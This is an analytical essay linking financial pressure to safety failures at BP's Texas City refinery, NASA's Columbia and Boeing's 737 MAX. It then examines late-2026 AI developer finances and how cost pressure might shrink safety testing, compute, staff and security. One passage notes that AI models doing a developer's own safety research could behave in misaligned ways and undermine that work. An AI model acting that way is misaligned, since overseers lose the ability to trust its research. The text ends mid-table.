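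Both studies could be right if listing improves the kinds of safety that outsiders watch and weakens the rest. This idea is supported by what happened after Congress required listed mine owners to include their mine safety records, which were already public, in their financial reports. According to Gilje and Wittry, Christensen and colleagues found in 2017 that safety then improved and output per worker fell. Managers apparently took more care once investors were likely to read the figures. But none of these studies measured spending on safety, so they can't show which precautions the companies had been cutting.

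### When does the pursuit of profit make people safer?

Profit-seeking is most likely to improve safety when a safety lapse quickly stops production. The nuclear plants are the clearest example, because the same maintenance prevented malfunctions and kept electricity flowing. In the coal mines, owners seem to have increased output by taking more risks. Factories probably fall in between. A well-organised production line can be both faster and safer, but rushing to meet a quarterly forecast injures people.

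It also helps if customers can judge quality and leave. A study by Bernstein and Sheen, cited by Cohn and colleagues, found that restaurants' health ratings improved after private-equity buyouts. A restaurant with a bad rating may lose customers, but a frail patient can't easily compare nursing homes or move out of a bad one. Constantine Yannelis, one of the researchers on the nursing-home study, says in Quartz's *Nursing homes owned by private equity have higher death rates* that the homes have little financial incentive to provide better care or even to keep patients alive. Nursing homes also earn margins of only 1 to 2 percent a year, so an owner who wants a high return has few ways to get it other than spending less on staff.

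Customers can't judge the safety of a nuclear plant either, but a strict regulator can do it for them. Hausman stresses that the result depends on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants and might not hold under weaker rules. Frequent inspection may not be enough without that power or heavy penalties. The law requires at least four inspections a year at underground coal mines, yet the median mine in Gilje and Wittry's data paid only $2,300 a year in fines, a tiny sum compared with the value of the extra coal.

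Debt makes a good safety outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out, since injuries fell after buyouts that usually added a lot of debt. The nursing homes had much higher interest payments, thin margins and patients who could not easily leave, so their owners needed to cut costs and had little to lose by cutting care.

Even where safety is profitable, the profit motivates an owner to invest in it only if the owner expects to stay in business. Hausman warns that the nuclear result may not apply to a plant that is about to close, because its owner might skip some repairs.

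## How did cost cuts contribute to major accidents?

Official investigators read internal emails and interview staff, so they can sometimes show how a smaller budget led to a particular accident. Statistical studies can't do this, although they can show that firms under financial pressure have more accidents. Investigators have examined an explosion at a BP oil refinery, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and the failures of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. The evidence that spending cuts contributed is strongest for the BP explosion.

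### BP's Texas City refinery, 2005

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room display showed about 8 feet. The tower overflowed into a disposal system whose stack opened into the air. Liquid shot out of the stack and turned to vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

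*Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the federal Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, describes more than a decade of cuts at BP's Texas City refinery. Maintenance spending there fell by 41 percent between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. When BP and Amoco merged in 1999, BP's chief executive told every business unit to cut its cash costs by at least 25 percent. The head of another refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City's managers came close to the target within a year.

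These cuts affected both the training and the workload of control room operators. Between 1998 and 2004, the training department that served the refinery lost half its budget and shrank from 28 people to eight. Managers replaced classroom teaching with computer lessons and didn't buy simulators, on which operators could have practised handling a start-up that went wrong. They also merged two control room jobs, so that one operator ran two units, and later added a third. BP estimated that running all three took ten and a half hours of a 12-hour shift in normal conditions. On the day of the explosion, the operator also had to manage the start-up, and he had worked 29 days in a row. Five months earlier, a supervisor had told managers that the job needed two people.

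A flare, which burns off escaping gas, would have made the disposal system much safer. In 2002, engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make the pipe big enough to serve this unit too. A smaller pipe would save $150,000. The refinery manager chose the smaller pipe and gave an instruction to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases". The explosion later cost more than $1.5 billion. Connecting the unit to the flare would presumably have cost more than the $150,000 saved on the pipe. Amoco and BP had also turned down several earlier proposals to replace stacks like this unit's, mainly because of the expense.

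BP's executives in London saw a 2002 study that warned of a possible major accident at the refinery, which had had more than 80 leaks of oil or gas in two years. That October, the head of refining told managers that the business was in financial "crisis mode", and the managers made further cuts. Later that month, a second review linked the refinery's poor condition to the fall in maintenance spending. In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents".

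Eight days before the explosion, the site's safety plan warned that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". That forecast was in line with the refinery's record: 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years, an average of one every 16 months.

BP's executives considered stepping in but held back because the injury rate had improved. In 2004 the refinery reported its lowest injury rate ever. That rate mostly reflects accidents that hurt one person at a time, such as falls. It was also the only safety measure in the staff bonus formula, in which costs counted for half and safety for a tenth. Meanwhile, escapes of hazardous material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The studies of debt and workplace injuries mostly count injuries from accidents like falls, so they are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

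The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery. It spent 33 percent more on maintenance in 2003 and 2004, but much of the increase went on breakdowns and unplanned shutdowns. An industry comparison suggested that it was spending more than similar refineries, so managers set a goal of cutting maintenance by 25 percent. Old, neglected equipment is expensive to keep running, so high repair bills can look like waste to someone comparing budgets.

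BP disputed the claim that budget cuts had harmed safety. A spokesman said the company's own inquiry had not identified funding as a root cause, according to EHS Today's *CSB: Lack of OSHA Oversight Played Role in BP Blast*. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), led by former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had not always provided enough resources, but could not determine whether it had ever intentionally withheld safety funding to save money. The panel was instructed not to assign blame or investigate the cause of the explosion, so its caution is weak evidence in BP's favour.

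Some of the deadliest mistakes had little to do with money, which is a better reason to be cautious about blaming cost cuts. All 15 people killed were in or near temporary office trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the disposal drum. BP had put the trailers there mainly for convenience. Moving them, or sending everyone away during the start-up, would probably have saved those lives at little cost.

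### The space shuttle Columbia, 2003

NASA has no shareholders, but it depends on Congress and the White House for money. Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal on the official inquiry, noted that the shuttle's budget and workforce fell by 40 percent in the 1990s. NASA was also trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, and managers gave staff a screensaver that counted down the days.

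In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had chaired NASA's outside safety panel, told Congress that he had never been so concerned about the shuttle. He worried more about a slow loss of safety margin that nobody would notice in time than about the next flight. That October, a piece of insulating foam fell off a shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit one of its booster rockets, but NASA kept flying shuttles.

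In January 2003, foam from the same part of the tank struck Columbia's left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

Investigators of the 1986 Challenger disaster had criticised NASA's "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of people, independence and authority. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had therefore expected to find a strong safety organisation. NASA assured the board that any employee could stop an operation, but the board found that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting evidence.

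In a synopsis that Spaceflight Now published, the board cautiously called the accident "likely related in some degree to NASA's budgets", along with the agency's history, culture and politics. This caution seems right, because foam had been falling off shuttles since the first flight in 1981, long before the cuts of the 1990s, and photographs would have cost NASA little. The cuts may better explain why the safety staff were too weak to insist on an answer. The Christian Science Monitor's *A harsh critique of NASA's culture* reports that analysts also blamed Congress and the White House for underfunding the shuttle, so the people who set the budget were even further from the engineers than BP's executives were.

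### Boeing's 737 MAX

Boeing came under pressure in 2010, when Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. Boeing responded by fitting larger engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. Airlines would save money if their pilots could switch to the new model without simulator training. Boeing was so determined to avoid a training requirement that it promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if regulators imposed one.

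The new engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and pilots' manuals did not explain it. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the aircraft describes several missed warnings. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in a 2016 survey 39 percent of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, so it is more political than an accident board's report, but much of it relies on Boeing's own documents.

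In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the 737 factory, urged his superiors to stop production because exhausted employees were rushing to catch up with the schedule. His warning was about assembly, but the main problem in both 737 MAX crashes was design. It was more relevant to an accident on January 5, 2024, when a panel covering an unused exit blew off a nearly new 737 MAX soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at the factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts meant to hold it in place.

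In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and supervision, and criticised the FAA's oversight. The board did not name cost-cutting as the cause. Three months later, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague who approved aircraft on the FAA's behalf to sign off a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule.

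Boeing was highly profitable while it developed the 737 MAX, and it made more than $10 billion in 2018. It then lost money every year from 2019 to 2023, partly because regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the crashes. A safety failure can therefore leave a company under financial strain as it tries to prevent the next one. This sequence also makes it hard to tell whether Boeing's losses contributed to the missing bolts or whether both came from older problems in how it ran its factories.

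### Drift towards an accident

The Danish safety researcher Rasmussen (1997) explained in *Risk management in a dynamic society* how an organisation can become dangerous without anyone deciding to take a large risk. He pictured people at work as free to move within three boundaries. If they cross the first, the firm fails financially; if they cross the second, the workload becomes unbearable; and if they cross the third, the work is no longer safe.

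Managers ask for lower costs to avoid financial failure, and employees find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overwork. Both pressures move the organization towards the third boundary. People constantly try small changes and keep those that save money or effort. Safety campaigns push the other way, but only while somebody keeps them up.

The third boundary is hard to see in time to stop, because hazardous plants have several layers of protection and weakening one usually has no visible effect. Suppose a disaster happens only if four safeguards fail at once, and each fails independently in one start-up out of ten. The risk of disaster is then one in 10,000 per start-up. If cuts make each safeguard fail three times in ten, the risk rises to about one in 120. Each cut alone triples the risk, but all four together multiply it by 81. A plant with ten start-ups a year would still run for about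 12 years on average before a disaster, and in that time its managers would have good reason to think the cuts had been harmless.

Real safeguards may do worse than this, because cutting a shared budget can weaken them all. At Texas City, the tower's level indicator, sight glass and high-level alarm were all out of order. The Chemical Safety Board found that liquid had risen above the indicator's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. The disposal stack had also released flammable material in eight serious incidents since 1994, none of which caused a disaster. An AI developer that shortened its testing might likewise release several models before anything went wrong.

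Rasmussen also observed that whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts other people have taken. His example was the ferry that capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments had handled cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and crew routines, and each had tried to save time or money. Nobody making these decisions could see their combined effect.

Safety information often becomes less specific by the time it reaches senior managers. The Baker Panel found that BP combined its refineries' safety figures as they were passed up, so the division's executives no longer saw separate formal results for each refinery. At Texas City, an internal inquiry into a 2004 fire concluded that "bad news is not encouraged". But missing information can't fully excuse BP's leaders, because a month before the explosion, two senior executives attended a presentation on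 the refinery's poor condition, its budget cuts and the three deaths there in 2004.

Rasmussen's account fits all of these cases, but perhaps too easily, because it doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift or when it will have an accident. Almost any disaster can therefore seem to confirm it. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that his assumptions lead to the result he expected, but not that they are true of real companies.

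### What about the firms that had no disaster?

Investigators study organisations that have had accidents, but many others cut costs without having one. If eight refineries in ten cut maintenance and the cuts don't affect safety, investigators will still find that cuts preceded about eight explosions in ten. If the cuts instead triple the risk of an explosion, the figure will be about nine in ten. A handful of inquiries can't show which is true, even if all of them find earlier cuts.

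Hindsight adds to the problem. Rasmussen pointed out that people almost never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident it is easy to find somebody who broke one. It is probably just as easy to find a rejected budget request or an email from a worried employee, because most large companies must have plenty of both. Nobody publishes the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The inquiries give stronger evidence about how an accident happened than about how often cost cuts cause one. At Texas City, investigators connected particular savings to particular failures on the day, such as the missing second operator and the stack without a flare. Those links would hold even if a hundred other refineries had made the same savings without an accident. But a manager couldn't use them to work out how much danger a 10 percent cut would add, or whether a different refinery could make the same cut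 safely.

A rough comparison with BP's other refineries suggests that orders from London didn't have the same effect everywhere. The Baker Panel found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's American refineries, including poor discipline and complacency about major hazards. But it praised the open and trusting atmosphere at Cherry Point, in Washington state, where operators also trained on simulators. Texas City had older problems from its years under Amoco and had gone through nine managers since 1997.

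The other four refineries may also have been unsafe, even though none of them exploded. In December 2005, nine months after the Texas City disaster, workers at BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, overfilled a similar tower during a start-up, and flames shot out of two furnaces. In 2022, a fire killed two workers at the refinery in Toledo, Ohio, which BP by then owned jointly with another company. The Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) connects that fire with the one at Texas City 17 years earlier.

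## How much financial pressure are AI developers under?

In early December 2026, no frontier AI developer appeared to be in financial distress. OpenAI was the closest, because it was spending far more than it took in and investors had become reluctant to give it more money. Anthropic had plenty of cash, but it had promised to buy so much computing power that it could pay for it only if its revenue kept growing. Google, Meta and SpaceX had other businesses to support their AI work.

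### Who owes the money?

The companies that build and own data centres owe most of the debt behind the AI boom. The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres mainly with their own money. They now rely more on landlords, private lenders and special purpose vehicles, which are separate companies set up to own a single project, according to Markus' Academy's *Data Centers*, a summary of research by the Columbia finance professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. A special purpose vehicle borrows the money itself, so the vehicle, not the technology company, owes the debt.

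Cloud firms, which rent out computing power, also borrow heavily. Specialist cloud firms have borrowed about $35 billion against AI chips and other assets, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*. One of them, CoreWeave, earned about two-thirds of its 2025 revenue from Microsoft. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about two years longer than the average customer contract supporting it, so if customers leave when their contracts end, CoreWeave will still owe its lenders. The chipmaker Nvidia reduced this risk in September 2025 by agreeing to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until early 2032, in a deal worth $6.3 billion.

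Developers are mostly tenants and customers of these borrowers, so they can depend on a lot of debt while owing little themselves. In June 2026, for example, the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone created a vehicle to borrow $35 billion for Anthropic's computing capacity. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, so Anthropic owes rent to the vehicle, which owes the lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traces nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's expansion.

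### Meta's Hyperion data centre

Schmedders (2026) describes how Meta paid for Hyperion, a huge data centre under construction in Louisiana, in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*. Meta formed a joint venture in which it owns 20 percent and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80 percent. A financing vehicle called Beignet then borrowed about $27 billion, around 90 percent of the project's value.

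Meta's rent helps to repay the project's lenders. The project has only $1.12 of cash available for every $1 due to them (Van Nieuwerburgh, *Financing the AI Buildout*, 2026). If that cash fell by more than about 11 percent, the lenders would not be paid in full.

The leases can run until 2049, but Meta can leave when they come up for renewal every four years. If it does, the assets go up for sale, and Meta has to cover any shortfall below an agreed minimum price. If the minimum were $20 billion and the assets sold for $14 billion, for example, Meta would owe $6 billion. Leaving would probably cost Meta most when it most wanted to leave, because a slump in AI would reduce both its need for the data centre and the price buyers would offer.

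So the lenders depend on Meta whether it stays or leaves. S&P, a credit rating agency, evidently agrees. When it changed its outlook on Meta to negative, meaning it might lower the company's rating, it did the same for Beignet and for a second vehicle, which had raised about $12.5 billion to help build a Meta data centre in El Paso, Texas.

### OpenAI needs investors' money

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. These figures come from people familiar with its finances, as reported in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

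The company has tried to cover part of this by selling shares privately. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it later cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by early December the company had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time. At OpenAI's expected 2027 rate of spending, $20 billion would last six months and $11 billion a little over three.

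OpenAI faces a financing constraint. It has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. It also plans to go public in 2027, and two investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion. As a private company, OpenAI doesn't publish full accounts, so outsiders can't easily tell how close it is to financial distress.

Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50 percent more than in the second. By the end of September, its annualised revenue, or what it would earn in a year at its latest pace, was roughly $50 billion.

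That pace may have levelled off since. OpenAI expects about $35 billion of revenue for 2026, and its quarterly results imply that it earned about $22.4 billion in the first nine months. That leaves $12.6 billion for the last quarter, or about $50 billion a year again. The forecast may be cautious, but OpenAI has also been too optimistic. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the earlier $50 billion figure was $20 billion less than OpenAI had told investors a month before.

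OpenAI's plan for 2027 assumes that revenue will triple to about $105 billion. If revenue instead reached $84 billion, a fifth below plan but still 2.4 times the 2026 figure, OpenAI would burn $61 billion rather than $40 billion unless it cut costs. It could probably save some of the difference, because serving fewer customers takes less computing power, but only if its contracts allow it to buy less computing power.

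### Conflicting figures for OpenAI

News reports put OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter at either $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion. The figures can both be right because only the larger one includes the shares that OpenAI gives its employees as pay, which cost $2.6 billion that quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese financial news report.

Neither figure is the company's cash burn, which is the better guide to whether OpenAI can pay its bills.

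In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. In a presentation prepared in July, it put the figure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. The July figure may be higher partly because it covers "infrastructure" as well as computing power (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*).

Both figures are plans that OpenAI can change on its own, whereas changing a signed contract requires the supplier's agreement. The figures therefore don't show how much OpenAI would owe if it stopped growing now, and they aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's total compute commitments.

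The July presentation also projected that OpenAI would burn $278 billion in cash from 2026 to 2030, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. Planned spending could rise while projected cash burn fell because OpenAI's partners are paying for much of the construction. But the presentation predates the news that OpenAI's spending sped up in the second half of the year, so the $278 billion figure may be out of date.

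### Anthropic has cash and very large commitments

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on October 26, 2026. In Mowshowitz's reading of it, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. In the third quarter it had $16.96 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $567 million, a small fraction of OpenAI's loss. The two companies' revenue figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

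Anthropic has since completed its share sale. On November 18 it priced 980 million shares at $83 each, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*). The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. By early December the company was worth about $1.4 trillion.

Some reports say that Anthropic raised more than $100 billion. They may include $26 billion from companies that supply its computing power, which Basis Desk's *Anthropic Prices Nasdaq IPO at $83 for $1.5T Valuation* (2026) mentions alongside the share sale. Some of the $81 billion from the share sale may also have gone to existing shareholders, since Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) said that some of them would be selling too. If Anthropic received all $81 billion and had spent little since October, it would now have over $200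 billion.

Even that is only about a quarter of what Anthropic has promised to spend on compute, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Mills reported that some of its contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal nearly 12 years of revenue.

The danger depends on when the payments fall due and how fast revenue grows. Spread evenly over ten years, the commitments would cost $80 billion a year, more than Anthropic's current annual revenue. But that revenue grew by about 47 percent between the second and third quarters, and another quarter of growth at that rate would bring it to about $100 billion a year. If growth stopped, Anthropic's cash would give it a few years to renegotiate or find new customers, while OpenAI would need new funding much sooner.

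### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google and Meta can pay for AI from their advertising profits, so neither needs its models to cover their own costs yet. Google's credit is also good enough to help other companies borrow. Quinn Emanuel's *AI Data Center Financing and Litigation Risks* lists a $3.2 billion arrangement in which Google agreed to pay the obligations of Fluidstack, a cloud firm, if Fluidstack could not. Google did this so that lenders would finance a data centre owned by another company, TeraWulf.

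Meta is also rich, but S&P's negative outlook suggests that Meta's spending has begun to weaken its credit. Meta must pay rent on the Hyperion and El Paso data centers, and it has guaranteed a minimum sale price for Hyperion.

SpaceX, which makes rockets and runs a satellite internet service, also has an AI unit that trains frontier models. The company sold shares to the public in June 2026 and raised $85.7 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). This makes financial distress unlikely in the near future. But the AI unit has to compete with the rocket and satellite businesses for the money, and the total doesn't show how much the unit will get.

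A rich parent company protects its AI unit from pressure by lenders, but not from pressure by the parent's shareholders. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) describes a week in late October when several large technology companies reported or forecast less capital spending than analysts had expected, and investors questioned whether data centres would earn enough. If shareholders want lower spending, a parent can cut its AI unit's budget even when it has plenty of cash.

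### Lenders and investors become more cautious

Borrowing for AI became harder for weaker companies in autumn 2026. Oracle, which has the lowest credit rating of the large cloud firms, had agreed to lease a data centre in New Mexico. The project is part of Stargate, a building programme led by OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Oracle's promise to pay rent helped the site's developers borrow about $18 billion from some 20 banks in 2025.

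The project then fell behind schedule, partly because a state official rejected some of its plans. In September 2026 Oracle notified the developer that it might delay payments because of events outside its control. *Oracle rekindles the data center debt risks* (Peck, 2026) reports that Oracle bonds due in 2055 were then trading at 77 cents on the dollar and that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default rose. Investors also briefly demanded more interest on debt for other data centres that Oracle planned to rent.

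Other borrowers had trouble too. CleanSpark, which is developing a data centre for Meta, had to offer investors large concessions in September, according to The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*. In October bankers marketed $5 billion of debt for an Anthropic-backed project in Norway. DiMauro and Hoffman (2026) argue in *Volta’s $5 billion debt deal is a pulse check* that the debt's high interest rate and a clause about credit ratings showed how nervous lenders were. By late October the bond investor Pimco had sold about half of the $18 billion of Meta data centre debt it had bought the year before.

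Between June and mid-November, the companies that supply the AI boom also lost $4.2 trillion in market value, although AI shares rallied at the end of November. Schmedders also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return.

The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published on November 18, warns that share prices depend on "very ambitious earnings expectations" and that AI firms keep adding debt. It also warns that circular financing, in which a supplier helps to fund its own customers, makes the real demand for AI hard to judge. Nvidia's promise to CoreWeave is similar, because it makes lenders more willing to fund purchases of Nvidia's chips.

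The ECB compared the AI boom to the dotcom bubble of the late 1990s and said that a wave of very large share sales could signal excessive optimism late in a boom, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). The ECB did not predict a crash, and investors were evidently still willing to take the risk, because Anthropic sold its shares that same day for more than the $70 to $78 it had expected.

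Higher borrowing costs will probably reach developers slowly. A cloud firm that pays more interest has to charge more for new contracts, but it may not be able to raise prices on existing ones. Developers that need a lot of new capacity will face higher prices first.

### Reasons to expect less trouble

OpenAI's losses and cash burn are alarmingly large relative to its revenue, but revenue is growing fast enough to shrink both ratios quickly. Its third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. Excluding stock-based pay, it lost $1.50 for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter and $1.09 in the third. If revenue does triple in 2027, a cash burn of $40 billion will be 38 percent of revenue, compared with about 129 percent in 2026.

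Epoch AI argues, using Anthropic as its example, that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI computing. In November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Lenders have since supplied nearly that much. The argument is persuasive for Anthropic, whose revenue rose more than sevenfold in the following year. It applies less well to OpenAI, whose latest funding round shows that investors distinguish between the two companies. A company that can borrow to buy chips, which lenders can seize if it defaults, may also still lack money for safety researchers.

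Developers may be able to renegotiate their contracts as well. Peck points out that Oracle's notice should give its bondholders some comfort, because it suggests that large cloud firms have some power to avoid paying for data centres that don't yet exist. A developer that is a cloud firm's main customer should have similar power, because the cloud firm might not easily find another tenant. But Oracle's notice did not cancel its lease, and renegotiating shifts losses to other companies. If OpenAI paid Oracle later, for example, Oracle would have less money for its own landlords and lenders, who might then charge more for the next data centre.

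### Which pressures does each developer face?

The table rates each developer on the four kinds of pressure as of early December 2026. The debt column includes rent and other fixed payments. The ratings are judgements, and those for Google and SpaceX are based on the least information.

| Developer | Distress | Debt and fixed payments | Market pressure | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not yet, but it relies on new funding | High, though the total under contract is unclear | High, with a funding round open and a public share sale planned for 2027 | High |
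| Anthropic | None now | High, at about $800 billion of compute commitments | High since its shares began trading | High |
| Google | None | Low compared with its profits | Moderate | High |
| Meta | None, despite a negative credit outlook | Moderate and rising | Moderate to high | High |
| SpaceX's AI unit | None visible | Unclear, because it is part of a larger company | High since the June share sale | High |

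Competition affects all AI developers. OpenAI regained customers in the third quarter partly by cutting prices sharply, and such cuts make it harder for any developer to earn a profit. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up developing its next models.

Only OpenAI faces both competition and a pressing need for money. Investors have committed $11 billion since September and still value the company at more than $1 trillion, so "distressed" would be too strong a word. But if investors stopped buying its shares, OpenAI would have to cut spending or borrow at high rates, and a year of slower growth could have the same effect.

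Anthropic is mainly under pressure to meet expectations of rapid growth. Its new shareholders paid a price that assumed this growth, and the company needs it to pay for its compute contracts. Shareholders cannot easily replace the managers, because the founders keep voting control, but they can sell their shares. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would reduce the value of its employees' shares. The cloud firms and financing vehicles that supply its computing power are less able to withstand slower growth than expected, because they must pay their lenders on fixed dates.

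## How could financial pressure change safety work at an AI company?

Financial pressure affects safety at an AI developer only through the company's own decisions, since a lender can't order it to test its models less. The company might reassign chips, freeze hiring or bring a launch forward. Outsiders would notice some of these decisions late and others not at all.

### Computing power and staff

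Computing power is probably the easiest thing to take from safety researchers, because a developer can reassign chips without firing anyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer at full speed uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. If it moved half of the safety share to customers, it would have about 6 percent more capacity to sell. In Gan's model, safety researchers would then learn about 15 percent more slowly. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because some of what they learn needs no dedicated computing power, and added computing power has diminishing returns for the rest.

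These figures are assumptions, but they show why the move could tempt a chief executive or head of research who needs revenue this quarter. Outsiders would not see it unless the company regularly published the safety share. Anthropic's estimate of 6 percent covers only one week.

A company-wide hiring freeze could shrink a safety team even if nobody meant to weaken safety. A team of 100 that loses 15 percent of its members each year and can't replace them would have 72 people left after two years, when it may have more models to test. Safety teams are already small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, wrote that everyone focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Outsiders could count job adverts and announced departures, but they would not learn which projects had stopped.

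A developer short of staff could give more of its safety work to its own models. Anthropic already tells investors that its models increasingly perform its research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company also acknowledges that human oversight can fail under pressure to improve productivity (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). BP's managers created a similar problem at Texas City when they gave one control room operator three units to run.

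### Testing and release

Testers with less time are more likely to miss rare dangerous behavior. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one task out of every 1,000. Testers who run 3,000 tasks have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. If an earlier launch date leaves time for only 1,000 tasks, the chance falls to 63 percent. The product team will usually want the earlier launch and the safety team will usually want the extra tests, so the chief executive probably has to choose. Outsiders might notice a shorter list of tests in the safety report that comes with a new model, but they would find it hard to tell whether the missing tests mattered.

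A company can also run every test and then accept a worse result. Developers set release thresholds, levels of danger at which they promise to hold a model back or add safeguards. Executives and directors can rewrite a threshold or interpret a borderline result generously. Outsiders will see the rewritten threshold if the policy is public, but they probably won't see the generous interpretation.

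Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the company's prospectus shows who can pause a release, and advises investors to find out whether that person would keep that authority if the company missed a revenue target. Other investors may worry more about the pause itself. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst tells investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models.

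Even when a company stops completely, it can be hard for outsiders to tell why. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a blog post from that month, points out that from outside the suspension looked much like a voluntary pause.

### Products, security and disclosure

A company that needs revenue may sell riskier products, or sell to customers it would once have refused. It might let an AI agent spend a customer's money with fewer confirmations. Sales and product managers would propose such changes, and outsiders would see the launch but not the objections to it. Refusing business can be expensive. Nolan reports that after Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, President Trump said in February 2026 that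 he had told federal agencies to stop using them. A company with only a few months of cash left would have found it much harder to refuse.

Weakening security is the cut most like an airline postponing an overhaul. Strict controls on a model's weights cost money and slow researchers down, so a company that is short of money and in a hurry has two reasons to relax them. The head of security may object, but whoever sets the budget decides. People outside the company won't notice the change until someone steals the weights, and they may not find out even then.

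Publishing less about safety saves little money, but it can protect the share price and help the company in court. Chakravorti reports that Anthropic tells its investors its public warnings about AI could be used against it in lawsuits. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's prospectus already plays down the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Outsiders would see shorter or later reports, which would make any other safety cuts harder for them to detect.

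### Why delay may cost the most

A developer that earns $50 billion a year, roughly OpenAI's current pace, takes in about $4.2 billion a month. If holding back a new model for a month loses a tenth of that month's revenue, the delay costs about $417 million, enough to pay more than 400 safety researchers $1 million each for a year. The tenth and the $1 million are assumptions, and the table shows how the cost changes with the size of the company and the share of revenue it loses.

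| Annual revenue | Month's delay loses 2% of revenue | Loses 10% | Loses 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
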